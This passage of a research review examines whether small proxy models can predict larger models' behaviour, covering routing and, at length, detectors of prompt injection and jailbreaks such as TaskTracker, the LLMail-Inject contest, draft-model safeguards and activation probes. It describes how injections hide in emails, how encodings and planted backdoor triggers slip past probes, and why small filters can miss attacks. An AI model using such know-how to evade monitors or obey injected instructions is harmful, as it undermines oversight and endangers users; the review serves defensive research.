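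Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), a separate group, ran a broader version of this test in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. They used two public collections, RouterBench and SPROUT, which record how 11 and 13 older models, respectively (up to 405 billion parameters), answered tens of thousands of questions. They held out one source benchmark at a time and tested on it. Their proxy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from which they took the last token's activation at layer 21. Their control was a text-embedding model of the same size.

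The simplest router in the study finds the 100 training questions most similar to a new question and picks the model that did best on them after a penalty for cost. The router's score is its accuracy minus that penalty, averaged over thirteen penalty levels.

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| 100 nearest questions, text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
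| 100 nearest questions, text embedding, same answer format | 0.697 | 0.758 |
| 100 nearest questions, Qwen activations | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Prefill router, same Qwen encoder | 0.695 | 0.783 |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, routing by the text embedding worked no better than always using one model. Routing by the activations worked better, and the activations also improved nearly every other routing rule that Torti and colleagues tried.

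The third row suggests why. With the text embedding, only 76% of the nearest questions on RouterBench and 59% on SPROUT had the same answer format as the new question (multiple choice or free-form). With the activations, the shares were almost 100% and 90%. When the researchers restricted the text embedding to questions in the same format, it recovered about nine tenths of the gain on RouterBench and about a quarter on SPROUT. This restriction also changes which benchmarks the neighbours come from, so format may not be the whole cause. But much of the proxy's advantage on RouterBench may come from distinguishing multiple-choice questions from the rest, which should be possible without a language model. SPROUT is better evidence that the activations capture more than format, especially because the researchers chose layer 21 after exploring RouterBench.

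### Why a signal about the problem goes a long way

A small model can predict several larger ones at once because much of what it has to predict is the same for all of them. Milios and Pal measured this for output length and found that questions that get a long answer from one model generally get long answers from the others. Where they had several answers to the same problem, 71% to 99% of the variance in a target's log length was between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. The lengths of the other targets' answers explained 42% to 96% of the variance, with one exception.

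The shared part is large enough that a new target can be added with only ten graded examples. The method takes the average prediction for the existing targets and fits a small correction to those examples, without training a new probe on the scout's activations. The resulting routers saved 19% to 27% on four of five datasets.

The shared property is only partly difficulty. On maths and most coding datasets, harder problems get longer answers, and the share of other models that solve a problem explains between a third and just over half of the variance in length. On MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it explains less than a fifth, so the scout must be using other features of the question, such as the kind of task. A router that guessed length from predicted success alone cost considerably more.

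The scout can fail to predict length even when length depends mostly on the problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, over 90% of the variance in length is between problems, and largely the same problems produce long outputs across the targets. Knowing the true lengths would save 35.8%. The scout saved 9.4%, and no method that Milios and Pal tried captured more than about a quarter of the possible saving. As on LiveCodeBench, a problem's difficulty for the other models explains about half of the variation in length, but the scout's predictions contained much less information about difficulty here. Milios and Pal conclude that difficulty seems hard to predict from these prompts. That would make sense if a short problem statement can require a difficult algorithm.

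### High AUROC without knowing which model is right

Shared difficulty can also make a proxy look more specific to its target than it is. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 45 of 100 questions correctly and both fail the same 35. Of the remaining 20, A alone answers ten correctly and B alone answers the other ten. A proxy gives a high score to the 45 easy questions, a low score to the 35 hard ones, and the same middling score to the other 20. Its AUROC is 98% for predicting either model's success, but it can't help choose between them. A router using it would be right 55% of the time, the same as either model alone, while a perfect router would be right 65% of the time.

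Real proxies carry some information about individual models, but they predict how models differ less well than what they share. On LiveCodeBench, the scout explained 75% of the variance in the length that all targets share and 41% of the variance in how they differ. Across datasets, it explained 6% to 47% of the variance in the ratio between two targets' lengths, even though the differences are mostly stable from one attempt to the next. These partial predictions still help the router. When it used only the shared length, it kept 68% of its saving on LiveCodeBench and less than half on Omni-MATH and AIME.

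The weakness is most obvious when the choice is between two strong models. Milios and Pal paired deepseek-v4-flash with gpt-oss-120b at high effort and gave them the same price per token. The scout saved at most 7%, whereas knowing the true lengths would have saved 11% to 36%, depending on the dataset.

The accuracy results are similar. To beat the best single model, a router has to send some of the questions that model gets wrong to a model that gets them right. With the eleven strong models, the prefill router got 76.3% of questions right, against 65.4% for the best single model, and closed 46% of the gap to a perfect choice. But the best text router gained 8.3 points, compared with the prefill router's 10.9. The questions come from ten benchmarks, and different models may lead on different ones, so a router could gain a lot by recognising the benchmark alone. With the nine-model pool,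 where the best model was right 82.2% of the time, the prefill router gained only 1.2 points.

In the other two studies, the gains in accuracy mostly disappeared. The scout's most accurate setting scored slightly below the best single model on seven of nine datasets. Torti and colleagues found that on unfamiliar benchmarks, with cost ignored, none of their routers beat the best single model, whether they used activations or text. They add that some apparent opportunities to gain from routing may be luck, because a model that failed on a question might have got it right on another attempt. Repeated sampling would show how many of the disagreements between models are stable, but the two collections contain only one answer per model for each question.

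So far, the evidence supports using a small proxy to predict when a cheap model is good enough or when an answer will be long, but it gives much less support for using one to predict which of two strong models will be right.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

This problem also affects probes that read the target's own activations, such as the maths probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues, which predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's success. The human difficulty scores come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a problem's difficulty from students' results. Part of the gap between the two results is due to the labels, because the human scores are based on large numbers of students, while the model's success rate came from 50 attempts per problem for the smaller models and only five for gpt-oss-20b.

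A model's own success also becomes harder to predict from its activations as it reasons for longer, while human difficulty stays about as easy to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The probes' correlation with human difficulty stayed at 0.83 to 0.84, but their correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.50 to 0.40. On three other maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the AUROC for predicting success fell from 78% to 64%.

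One explanation is that the outcome depends increasingly on what happens during the reasoning, after the probe's measurement. Another is that a model that rarely fails provides few failures to learn from, and one of the three benchmarks has only 30 test problems, so the AUROCs are noisy. Some of the signal may also remain in a form that a linear probe can't use. A small neural network reached 76% at high effort, but it did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate.

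Human difficulty still predicts how much the model writes. At every effort level, gpt-oss-20b wrote more on problems that students find hard, including many that it solved reliably. This may help explain why a scout can save money even when its predictions of success are weak. A long answer often means that the problem looks hard, but a strong reasoning model may solve it anyway.

Success can still be predictable when the target runs at high effort. Varshney and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at high effort, and Qwen3.5-35B's activations predicted gpt-oss-20b's success with an AUROC of 87.9%. Their questions ranged from standard exam items to Humanity's Last Exam, a much wider spread of difficulty than in school competition maths. With a spread that wide, a proxy can probably separate easy questions from hard ones for almost any target, but its predictions will be least accurate for questions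 near the limit of what the target can do.

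## Do detectors that read a small model catch attacks on a larger one?

Detecting an attack is in one way easier than predicting whether it will succeed. An operator may want to block every attack, including those the target model would have resisted, so the small model only has to recognise the attack. Most studies test only this recognition. Only one of them, based on a public contest, put such a detector in front of a closed model while people tried to get past it.

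### Comparing activations before and after outside data

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?*, detects this by comparing two activations. The model first processes the user's request alone, then the request together with the outside data. Both times, TaskTracker records the final token's activation at one layer. It then computes

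change = activation with the data − activation without the data

and a linear probe classifies the change as clean or poisoned. A template around the text asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but the model never writes the list. On Mistral 7B, probes on single layers worked equally well without the template.

The subtraction removes much of what comes from the user's own request. Suppose one request alone gives the activation (4, 1), and adding a poisoned email changes it to (4.1, 3). Another request alone gives (1, 2.7), and adding a clean email changes it to (1.1, 2.9). With the emails added, the second entries are nearly the same, 3 and 2.9, although only one email is poisoned. But the changes in that entry are 2 and 0.2, which a probe can easily tell apart.

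Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on Wikipedia passages, some of which contained an extra task such as a trivia question. The test passages contained jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives AUROC for six models.

| Model read | First layer | Layer 15 | Best layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 72.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
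| Mistral 7B | 70.1% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 73.8% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Phi-3 14B | 61.6% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 66.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The smallest model did as well as the largest. The labels are the same for every target, so Phi-3 3.8B would also score 99.8% as a proxy for Llama-3 70B on this test.

Scores this high usually mean that a test is easy, and a probe might have succeeded simply by detecting a sudden change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore built a harder test for Phi-3 3.8B. The poisoned passages contained an instruction to answer a question about the passage, while the clean ones only mentioned the same question ("you may be wondering"). Scores for probes on the two earliest layers tested fell to 61.8% and 57.7%, but probes on the later layers still scored 98.9% or more. The later layers evidently distinguish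 an instruction to answer a question from a mention of it.

Another test used about 13,000 examples from a private Microsoft collection, with longer documents, subtler injections and unfamiliar languages and encodings. A probe on Phi-3 14B scored 93.4%. Meta's open text classifier, Prompt Guard, scored 72.8%. Microsoft's own text classifier, which had been trained on similar data, scored 95.9%. After retraining on the same data as Microsoft's classifier, the probe scored 98.9%.

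All of these labels describe the input. To test whether the signal also reflects the model's response, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the attacks and had GPT-4 check whether the model had carried out the injected task. They used a second version of TaskTracker, which measures a learned distance between the two sets of activations. The distances were about the same whether or not the model had followed the injection. So even when TaskTracker reads the target model's own activations, a high score indicates that the data contain instructions but is of little use for predicting whether the model will follow them.

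The score depends on what the user or developer has told the model to do with the data. When Mixtral summarised real chat logs, which are full of instructions that aren't attacks, the average distance was 1.15. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt included a strong warning to ignore any instructions in the logs. Ordinary clean passages averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. A proxy should therefore probably receive the same instructions as the target, or it may flag text that the target has been told to treat as data.

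Abdelnabi and colleagues suggested that an operator could keep one stable, possibly smaller model for detection while the main model changes, but they did not test this.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that came close to testing that suggestion. The 839 participants sent emails to a simulated email assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user had not asked for. They knew which defence they faced and could try as often as they liked. Of 461,640 submissions over two phases, 3,324 (0.7%) succeeded.

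The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open model with 14 billion parameters, or GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. The organisers could not read GPT-4o-mini's activations, so TaskTracker processed the same emails with an open model, which was Phi-3-medium in the first phase. In the second phase, the organisers added versions of TaskTracker that read Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 42 billion but uses only about 6.6 billion for each token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so the contest can show that one model can stand in for another, but not that this works when the first model is smaller.

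Participants also faced Microsoft's text classifier Prompt Shield and a language model prompted to judge whether the emails contained an injection. TaskTracker was trained on Prompt Shield's training data, so differences in training data should not explain much of Prompt Shield's weaker results, although TaskTracker also had its original training set.

On the hardest of four levels, with GPT-4o-mini as the target, 60% of the teams that tried got past Prompt Shield, 44% got past TaskTracker and 32% got past the judge. 17% beat all the defences at once. These shares come from at most 62 teams, so chance could account for part of the 16-point gap between Prompt Shield and TaskTracker. But the three defences fall in the same order by number of attempts. Across the first phase, teams that succeeded had made an average of 89 attempts against Prompt Shield, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against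 the judge, though the numbers varied widely between teams.

### Recall depends on which model the detector reads

After the contest, the organisers ran every detector on all the emails that had made a target call its email-sending tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The detectors' thresholds were strict enough to cause no false alarms on a set of synthetic emails.

| Detector | Recall, phase 1 | Recall, phase 2 |
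|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shield, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-3-medium | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-3.5-MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

TaskTracker's miss rate depended heavily on which proxy it read. In phase 1, it missed 23.9% of these attacks when it read Phi-3-medium and 11.9% when it read Phi-4, a newer model of the same size. This comparison somewhat favours the newer models, because participants had spent two months adapting their emails to the Phi-3-medium version and had never faced the others. In phase 2 they faced all three versions, and the two newer ones still caught more than 99% of the attacks. But the phase 2 emails came from only the two simpler mailbox set-ups, which may have made them easier to catch.

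TaskTracker's lead over Prompt Shield looks smaller after accounting for false alarms on real email. The organisers ran the detectors on 1,000 work emails from Enron, using the contest's thresholds, which may differ from those behind the recall figures. Prompt Shield flagged none of them. TaskTracker flagged 4.0% when it read Phi-3-medium and 5.7% when it read Phi-4, and the judge flagged 5.0%. Prompt Shield could therefore lower its threshold to catch more attacks before it raised as many false alarms as the others.

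To judge detection on a closed target, we would need the recall on emails that successfully attacked GPT-4o-mini, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report recall only for the two targets combined. Attacks succeeded more often on Phi-3-medium, so the combined figures may mostly reflect results on that model. The emails that worked on GPT-4o-mini also tended to be of a different kind.

The nearest substitute is a leaderboard from the first level of phase 2, which shows how many teams beat each detector on each target.

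| Detector | Teams that succeeded, Phi-3-medium as target | Teams that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini as target |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-3-medium | 19 | 5 |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 4 |
| TaskTracker reading Phi-4 | 13 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 3 |

The version of TaskTracker that reads Phi-3-medium kept its advantage over Prompt Shield when the target was GPT-4o-mini. It let through 19 teams to Prompt Shield's 23 when the target was Phi-3-medium, and 5 to 6 when the target was GPT-4o-mini, which is 83% as many in both cases. If TaskTracker needed to read the target itself, that advantage should have disappeared with GPT-4o-mini. TaskTracker also stopped more teams when it read Phi-4 than when it read Phi-3-medium, even when Phi-3-medium was the target. Both results are encouraging for proxies, but the counts for GPT-4o-mini are tiny, and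 the leaderboard doesn't show how many teams tried each combination.

The contest offers less evidence about whether a detector can distinguish attacks that will work from those that won't. The recall figures cover only emails that had worked on a target, and the false-alarm figures cover only ordinary mail. Across all defences in phase 1, the target called its tool in about 19% of the submissions flagged by a defence and 4% of the unflagged ones. This suggests that more effective emails are also easier to detect, but some levels had no detector, so everything sent to them counts as unflagged, and participants also sent harmless emails to see how the defences would react.

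TaskTracker also can't explain why one target follows the instructions in an email and the other ignores them, because a single proxy gives the email the same score for both.

### Do different models miss the same attacks?

Angell and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with similar representations tend to fail on the same prompts. In phase 1 of the contest, the Phi-3-medium and Phi-4 versions of TaskTracker also tended to miss the same attacks. At least one of them flagged 92.7% of the attacks, so both missed 7.3%. Individually, they missed 23.9% and 11.9%, so if their misses were unrelated, both would have missed only 2.8%.

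The overlap with the text classifier was smaller. Prompt Shield's first version and the Phi-3-medium version of TaskTracker missed the same 11.0% of attacks, and we would expect 9.5% if their misses were unrelated. With the Phi-4 version, the figures were 7.6% and 4.7%. Some attacks are probably harder for any detector. But probes on two related models also seem to miss some of the same attacks that a text classifier catches, perhaps because the probes also learned from the same examples.

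Weaknesses that the proxy shares with the target are a problem for a detector that reads the proxy's activations, because an email that confuses the target may confuse the proxy too. Shared weaknesses become useful if the operator lets the proxy respond to the prompt and checks whether the attack works on it.

### Letting the small model answer first

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A very small draft model writes 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, then reads the prompt with each answer and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If it labels more than 15% of the pairs unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system blocks the prompt before the target model processes it. The system also treats a refusal by the draft model as a warning sign.

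Written answers are easier to use than activations because a guard model can classify them without a trained probe. An answer can also make clear what a prompt obscures. In one example from Cai and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 classified a confusingly worded prompt as safe but flagged it when it was also given the target's answer.

An answer shows less than internal signals do about what else the small model might have written. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, at least four of the 20 will be unsafe only 13% of the time, so the system will usually let the prompt through. If the chance is 30% per draft, it will block the prompt 89% of the time. A probe might detect a weak tendency to comply from a single prefill, while sampling needs many answers to measure it.

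The drafts in this system aren't independent either. They come from beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, and these are often nearly identical. That may be why raising the number of drafts from 5 to 35 barely changed the share of missed attacks at most thresholds.

Cai and colleagues first measured how often attacks carry over from large models to small ones. They used automated methods to generate about 30,000 attack prompts against three targets (Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium), then gave the same prompts to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They defined the transfer rate as the share of cases in which both the target and the small model gave an unsafe answer.

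The rate depended heavily on the attack and the small model. It reached 88% for the best pairing with the GCG attack method, but no more than 53% with AutoDAN, where most rates were below 20%. SmolLM-135M was among the most responsive small models, while SmolLM2-135M, its successor of the same size, gave far fewer unsafe answers. A small model that gives fewer unsafe answers may therefore be less useful for detecting attacks on a larger one.

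The rate also varied by target. With prompts about violence, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M had rates of 70% to 90% for attacks against Llama-3-70B and Phi-3-medium, but often below 20% for attacks against Qwen1.5-72B. A rate can be low even if the small model responded to the attacks, because a case doesn't count as a transfer when the target resisted the prompt.

The small models almost never gave unsafe answers to ordinary questions. A small model can therefore be useful for detecting attacks even if some attacks fail on it, as long as it gives unsafe answers noticeably more often to attacks than to harmless prompts.

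### How many more attacks the drafts catch

The test of the full safeguard used only OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, with GCG and AutoDAN attacks on the same three targets. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone, drafts from OPT-125M cut missed attacks by 32.4% on average, and drafts from SmolLM-135M cut them by 29.0%. The standard deviation for OPT-125M was 32.9%, about as large as the average. The cut was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, so the average is not a reliable guide to performance on an unfamiliar attack.

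Cai and colleagues also compared using the drafts with having Llama Guard 2 read the target's actual answer. OPT-125M's drafts reduced missed attacks by an average of 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. The standard deviation is so large relative to the average that the drafts must have led to more missed attacks than the guard in at least one combination of attack and target. On Llama-3-70B, the drafts led to fewer missed attacks than the guard for every type of attack.

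The way Cai and colleagues count misses is one likely reason that answers from a model with 125 million parameters could be more informative than the target's own. They count every attack prompt that a guard passes as a miss, seemingly even if the target refused it. A guard that correctly finds nothing unsafe in the refusal would then get a miss, while a guard that flags a harmful draft from OPT-125M would get a catch. This scoring makes sense for a system meant to detect attacks, but it doesn't test whether the small model predicts the target's response.

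OPT-125M is also an odd choice for predicting whether a jailbreak will work, because it was not trained to refuse requests. It may continue a harmful request whether or not the wording would get past the target's safety training, so its unsafe drafts would mostly show that the request is harmful. A better test would use attack prompts on the same topics and check whether the drafts differ between those the target complies with and those the target refuses.

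The safeguard passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. A separate analysis with a more lenient threshold of 20% found that it passed 95%, so the actual false-alarm rate may be higher than 2%. The harmless prompts were general questions about writing, reasoning and knowledge. They didn't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which might well lead a small model with no safety training to write an alarming draft and cause a false alarm. Cai and colleagues discuss attackers who design prompts to get past both the draft model and the target, but they didn't test such attacks.

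### Harm detectors built on small models

Other detectors use a small model's activations to score text for harm in general, not for a particular target model. One example is *SIREN*, from *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It averages a text's activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe at every layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. From each layer, it keeps the activation entries with the largest probe weights and multiplies them by a factor that is higher for layers whose probes did well on validation data. A small neural network then combines the results into one prediction.

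Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same underlying models. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculate it separately for the harmful and safe classes and average the two. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks of prompts and responses.

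| Underlying model | F1, SIREN | F1, guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% |

Increasing the size of the model SIREN reads from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises its score by only 0.7 points, so a larger model helps little in recognising harmful text on these benchmarks. SIREN also reached an F1 of 84.0% on Llama-3.2-1B using only 571 of about 32,700 activation entries.

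The comparison with guard models favours SIREN because it was trained on examples from the same seven benchmarks, while the guard models had their own training data and definitions of harm. A fairer test used the written reasoning of other models, which SIREN had not seen in training. SIREN still beat the guard models, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter pair. When Jiao and colleagues had SIREN score this reasoning token by token, it tended to do better with smaller underlying models than with larger ones.

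Combining detectors from several models helped only slightly. The best combination used three models and reached 87.7%, one percentage point more than the best single model. This is another sign that models make many of the same mistakes, although some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmarks.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) used a simpler design than SIREN's, training a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activation at the last token. The network reached F1 scores of 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on Aegis 2.0. SIREN scored 83.8% and 82.9% with the same underlying model, though the two groups calculate F1 differently. Reading every layer may therefore matter less than SIREN's design suggests, at least when the probe is a neural network.

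An operator could use either detector to screen prompts for a larger model. Neither group tested this against a larger model's responses, and Khatri and colleagues state that they have not validated transfer to other models. Their highest score, 99.1% on a dataset called WildJailbreak, is also little evidence that their detector catches attacks. They left out the dataset's jailbreaks and used only its plainly worded requests, because they wanted to classify what a prompt asks for, not detect attempts to disguise it.

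## When does the small model miss what the large one understands?

When a proxy misses a harmful request, it may lack the computation that turns the text into activations a small classifier can use. It does not lack information, because it receives exactly the same text as the target, and with enough computing time, anyone could work out from that text whatever the target works out.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. Its probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected harmful content in plain text with an AUROC of 99.90%. Rewriting the text in five simple codes that the model could not read lowered the AUROC to about 60%. After the model was fine-tuned to read the codes, the same probe, without retraining, reached an AUROC of up to 98.85%. The coded text and the probe were the same before and after fine-tuning,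 so the improvement came from the change in the model.

If the original model were the proxy and the fine-tuned model the target, a detector on the proxy would be nearly useless for these inputs, even though the harm was almost as easy to detect from the target's activations as it was with plain text. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so a proxy can miss things even when it is the same size as the target.

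### What a limited reader can extract

Standard information theory does not capture this difference, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard definition, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing about those plans.

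Xu and colleagues therefore define a quantity called V-information, which depends on the reader. V is the set of prediction rules available to the reader, such as all linear probes. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns a probability to each possible label y. The reader's uncertainty about the label is the average loss of the best available rule:

H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log f\[x\](y) that any rule f in V can reach

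H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that ignore the input. V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V has to include rules that ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. When V is the set of linear probes, the loss is the cross-entropy that probe training already minimises.

Suppose half of a set of encoded prompts are harmful. Without using the prompts, the best prediction is a 50% probability for each label, which gives an average loss of 1 bit per prompt (using base-2 logarithms). Suppose the best linear probe on the target's activations assigns 90% to one label each time and is right for 90% of the prompts. Its average loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the V-information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the best linear probe on the proxy's activations does no better than chance, the V-information is zero. By the standard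 measure, the text carries the full 1 bit for both models.

Processing can increase V-information, even though it can't increase standard information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message adds no information but makes the message easier to predict from. A language model's layers do something similar when they turn text into activations that a linear probe can classify. So for a given label, the proxy's layers need to do enough of the processing that the target's layers do.

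A more powerful reader can make up part of the difference. *Conditional probing* (2021) explains that if V, the set of functions the reader can use, contains every possible function, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other without loss. A neural network might therefore find a signal in the proxy's activations that a linear probe can't. But a richer set of functions generally needs more labelled data for a reliable estimate. A reader powerful enough to redo all of the target's processing would itself be a large model, and a proxy is supposed to avoid the computation needed to run one.

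### Weaker understanding

Languages are a good test of how understanding affects detection, because models handle some much better than others. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built *OMNIGUARD*, a detector that averages Llama-3.3-70B's activations at one layer over all the tokens of a prompt. A small neural network then predicts from the average whether the prompt is harmful. The researchers translated 2,800 English training prompts into 52 other natural languages and 20 artificial encodings. They trained the detector on half of the resulting 73 languages and tested it on all of them.

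The layer was chosen by measuring how much more similar the model's representation of a sentence was to that of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences. This score peaked at layer 57 for natural languages. It was much lower for the encodings, so the model's representations of an encoded sentence and its English original were less similar.

OMNIGUARD averaged 86.2% accuracy over the 53 natural languages and 73.1% over the 20 encodings. On translated benchmarks, it averaged 84.9% over all languages and 81.9% over those left out of training. The small drop on the left-out languages suggests that the detector relies largely on representations the languages share.

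Verma and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether sentences in 72 of the languages were positive or negative. OMNIGUARD tended to detect harm more accurately in the languages where the model did better. But harm detection was sometimes fairly accurate even where the model's sentiment judgements were close to guessing. Recognising a dangerous topic may take less understanding than recognising an attitude. Many simple codes also turn a word into the same string each time, so a classifier trained on encoded examples could learn some of the strings even if the model can't read them.

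OMNIGUARD uses internal signals from the same model it guards, which somewhat limits the harm from its errors. Its accuracy tends to be lowest in the languages that model handles worst, where the model is also less likely to give useful help with a request. A detector that uses a separate proxy model lacks this protection, because the target model may perform well in a language that the proxy handles poorly.

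A detector can have a high average detection rate and still miss almost every input of one kind. Verma and colleagues built a second detector on Molmo-7B, a model that processes both images and text, and tested it on harmful requests written inside images. The detector caught 98.8% to 100% of the requests in four altered forms, but only 0.4% in a fifth, which used an encoding. Its average over the five forms was about 80%.

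#### Does a larger model make a better detector?

Size makes little difference on ordinary English text. In the SIREN experiments of Jiao and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters scored less than one point higher than one with 0.6 billion. Liu, He and colleagues compared more models in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They trained detectors on the last token's activations from several layers, using descriptions of sexual images and of harmless home scenes. Three of their four test sets contain mostly prompts for violent or sexual images, some of them reworded to get past filters. The fourth mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, so it differs most from the training data.

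| Model read | AUROC, average of four test sets | AUROC, mixed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 78.3% |

The larger model of each pair was between 2 points worse and 3 points better on average. On the mixed set, its AUROC was higher in all three pairs, by 3 to 11 points. This could be because the larger models' activations generalise better to unfamiliar text, but the evidence is weak, since accuracy on that set was about 84% for all six models. Also, for four of the models, the AUROC on two of the other sets equals the accuracy to three decimal places, so Liu and colleagues may have computed those values from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores.

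These results do not show that a small proxy is safe to rely on, because the tests contain few inputs on which a larger model's better understanding would matter. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters can read most of this text. None of these studies ran small and large models on the same rare languages and encodings, which would be a fairer test. Small models may also miss the danger in requests that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

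A model's size is also only a rough guide to how much it understands. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the detector caught more attacks when it used internal signals from Phi-4 than when it used those from Phi-3-medium, an older model of the same size.

The range of inputs that only the target understands is also likely to grow each time operators replace the target with a more capable model but keep the same proxy.

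In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, one can construct a language model and harmful prompts for it that no much faster filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that some puzzles can't be solved without a set amount of computing time. It uses an artificial model, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have such prompts, but it does rule out a general guarantee that a small, fast detector can protect any larger model.

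### Different training

A proxy as capable as the target can still miss something the target learned from training the proxy did not share. The clearest case is a planted trigger, where someone with access to the target's training data trains the target to stop refusing whenever a prompt contains a certain ordinary phrase. The phrase has no special meaning to any other model.

How much this matters depends on what the proxy predicts. If the rest of the prompt is an openly harmful request, a proxy can still recognise the harm. But a proxy that predicts whether the target will comply will be wrong, because it will expect the usual refusal. Training the proxy on the target's own responses doesn't help unless some training prompts happen to contain the trigger.

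If the harmful request is in a private code, the proxy may not even recognise that it is harmful. For example, the model fine-tuned by He and colleagues could read the five codes, but the original model could not. This could also happen with commercial models, because some providers let customers fine-tune them. A provider could fine-tune the proxy on the same data, but would then need a separate proxy for each customer's model.

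Ball and colleagues extended their theorem to this kind of situation. If the constructed model shares a secret key with the attacker, then under a weaker cryptographic assumption, more time does not help the filter as long as its running time stays polynomial.

#### Signals that affect one model more than another

Research on subliminal learning shows that two models can respond very differently to the same text. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

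In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined which differences between the models matter. Using small Pythia and OLMo models, they trained students on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students. The first three rows are for Pythia models.

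| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| None (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much weaker without one. Even changing the order of the training data reduced it a lot. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats, a Qwen student named cats its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

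*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the teacher's preference acts like a vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Some of the vector's effects would make sense in any model, such as more talk of owls, while others are specific to one model, such as slight changes in its choice of numbers.

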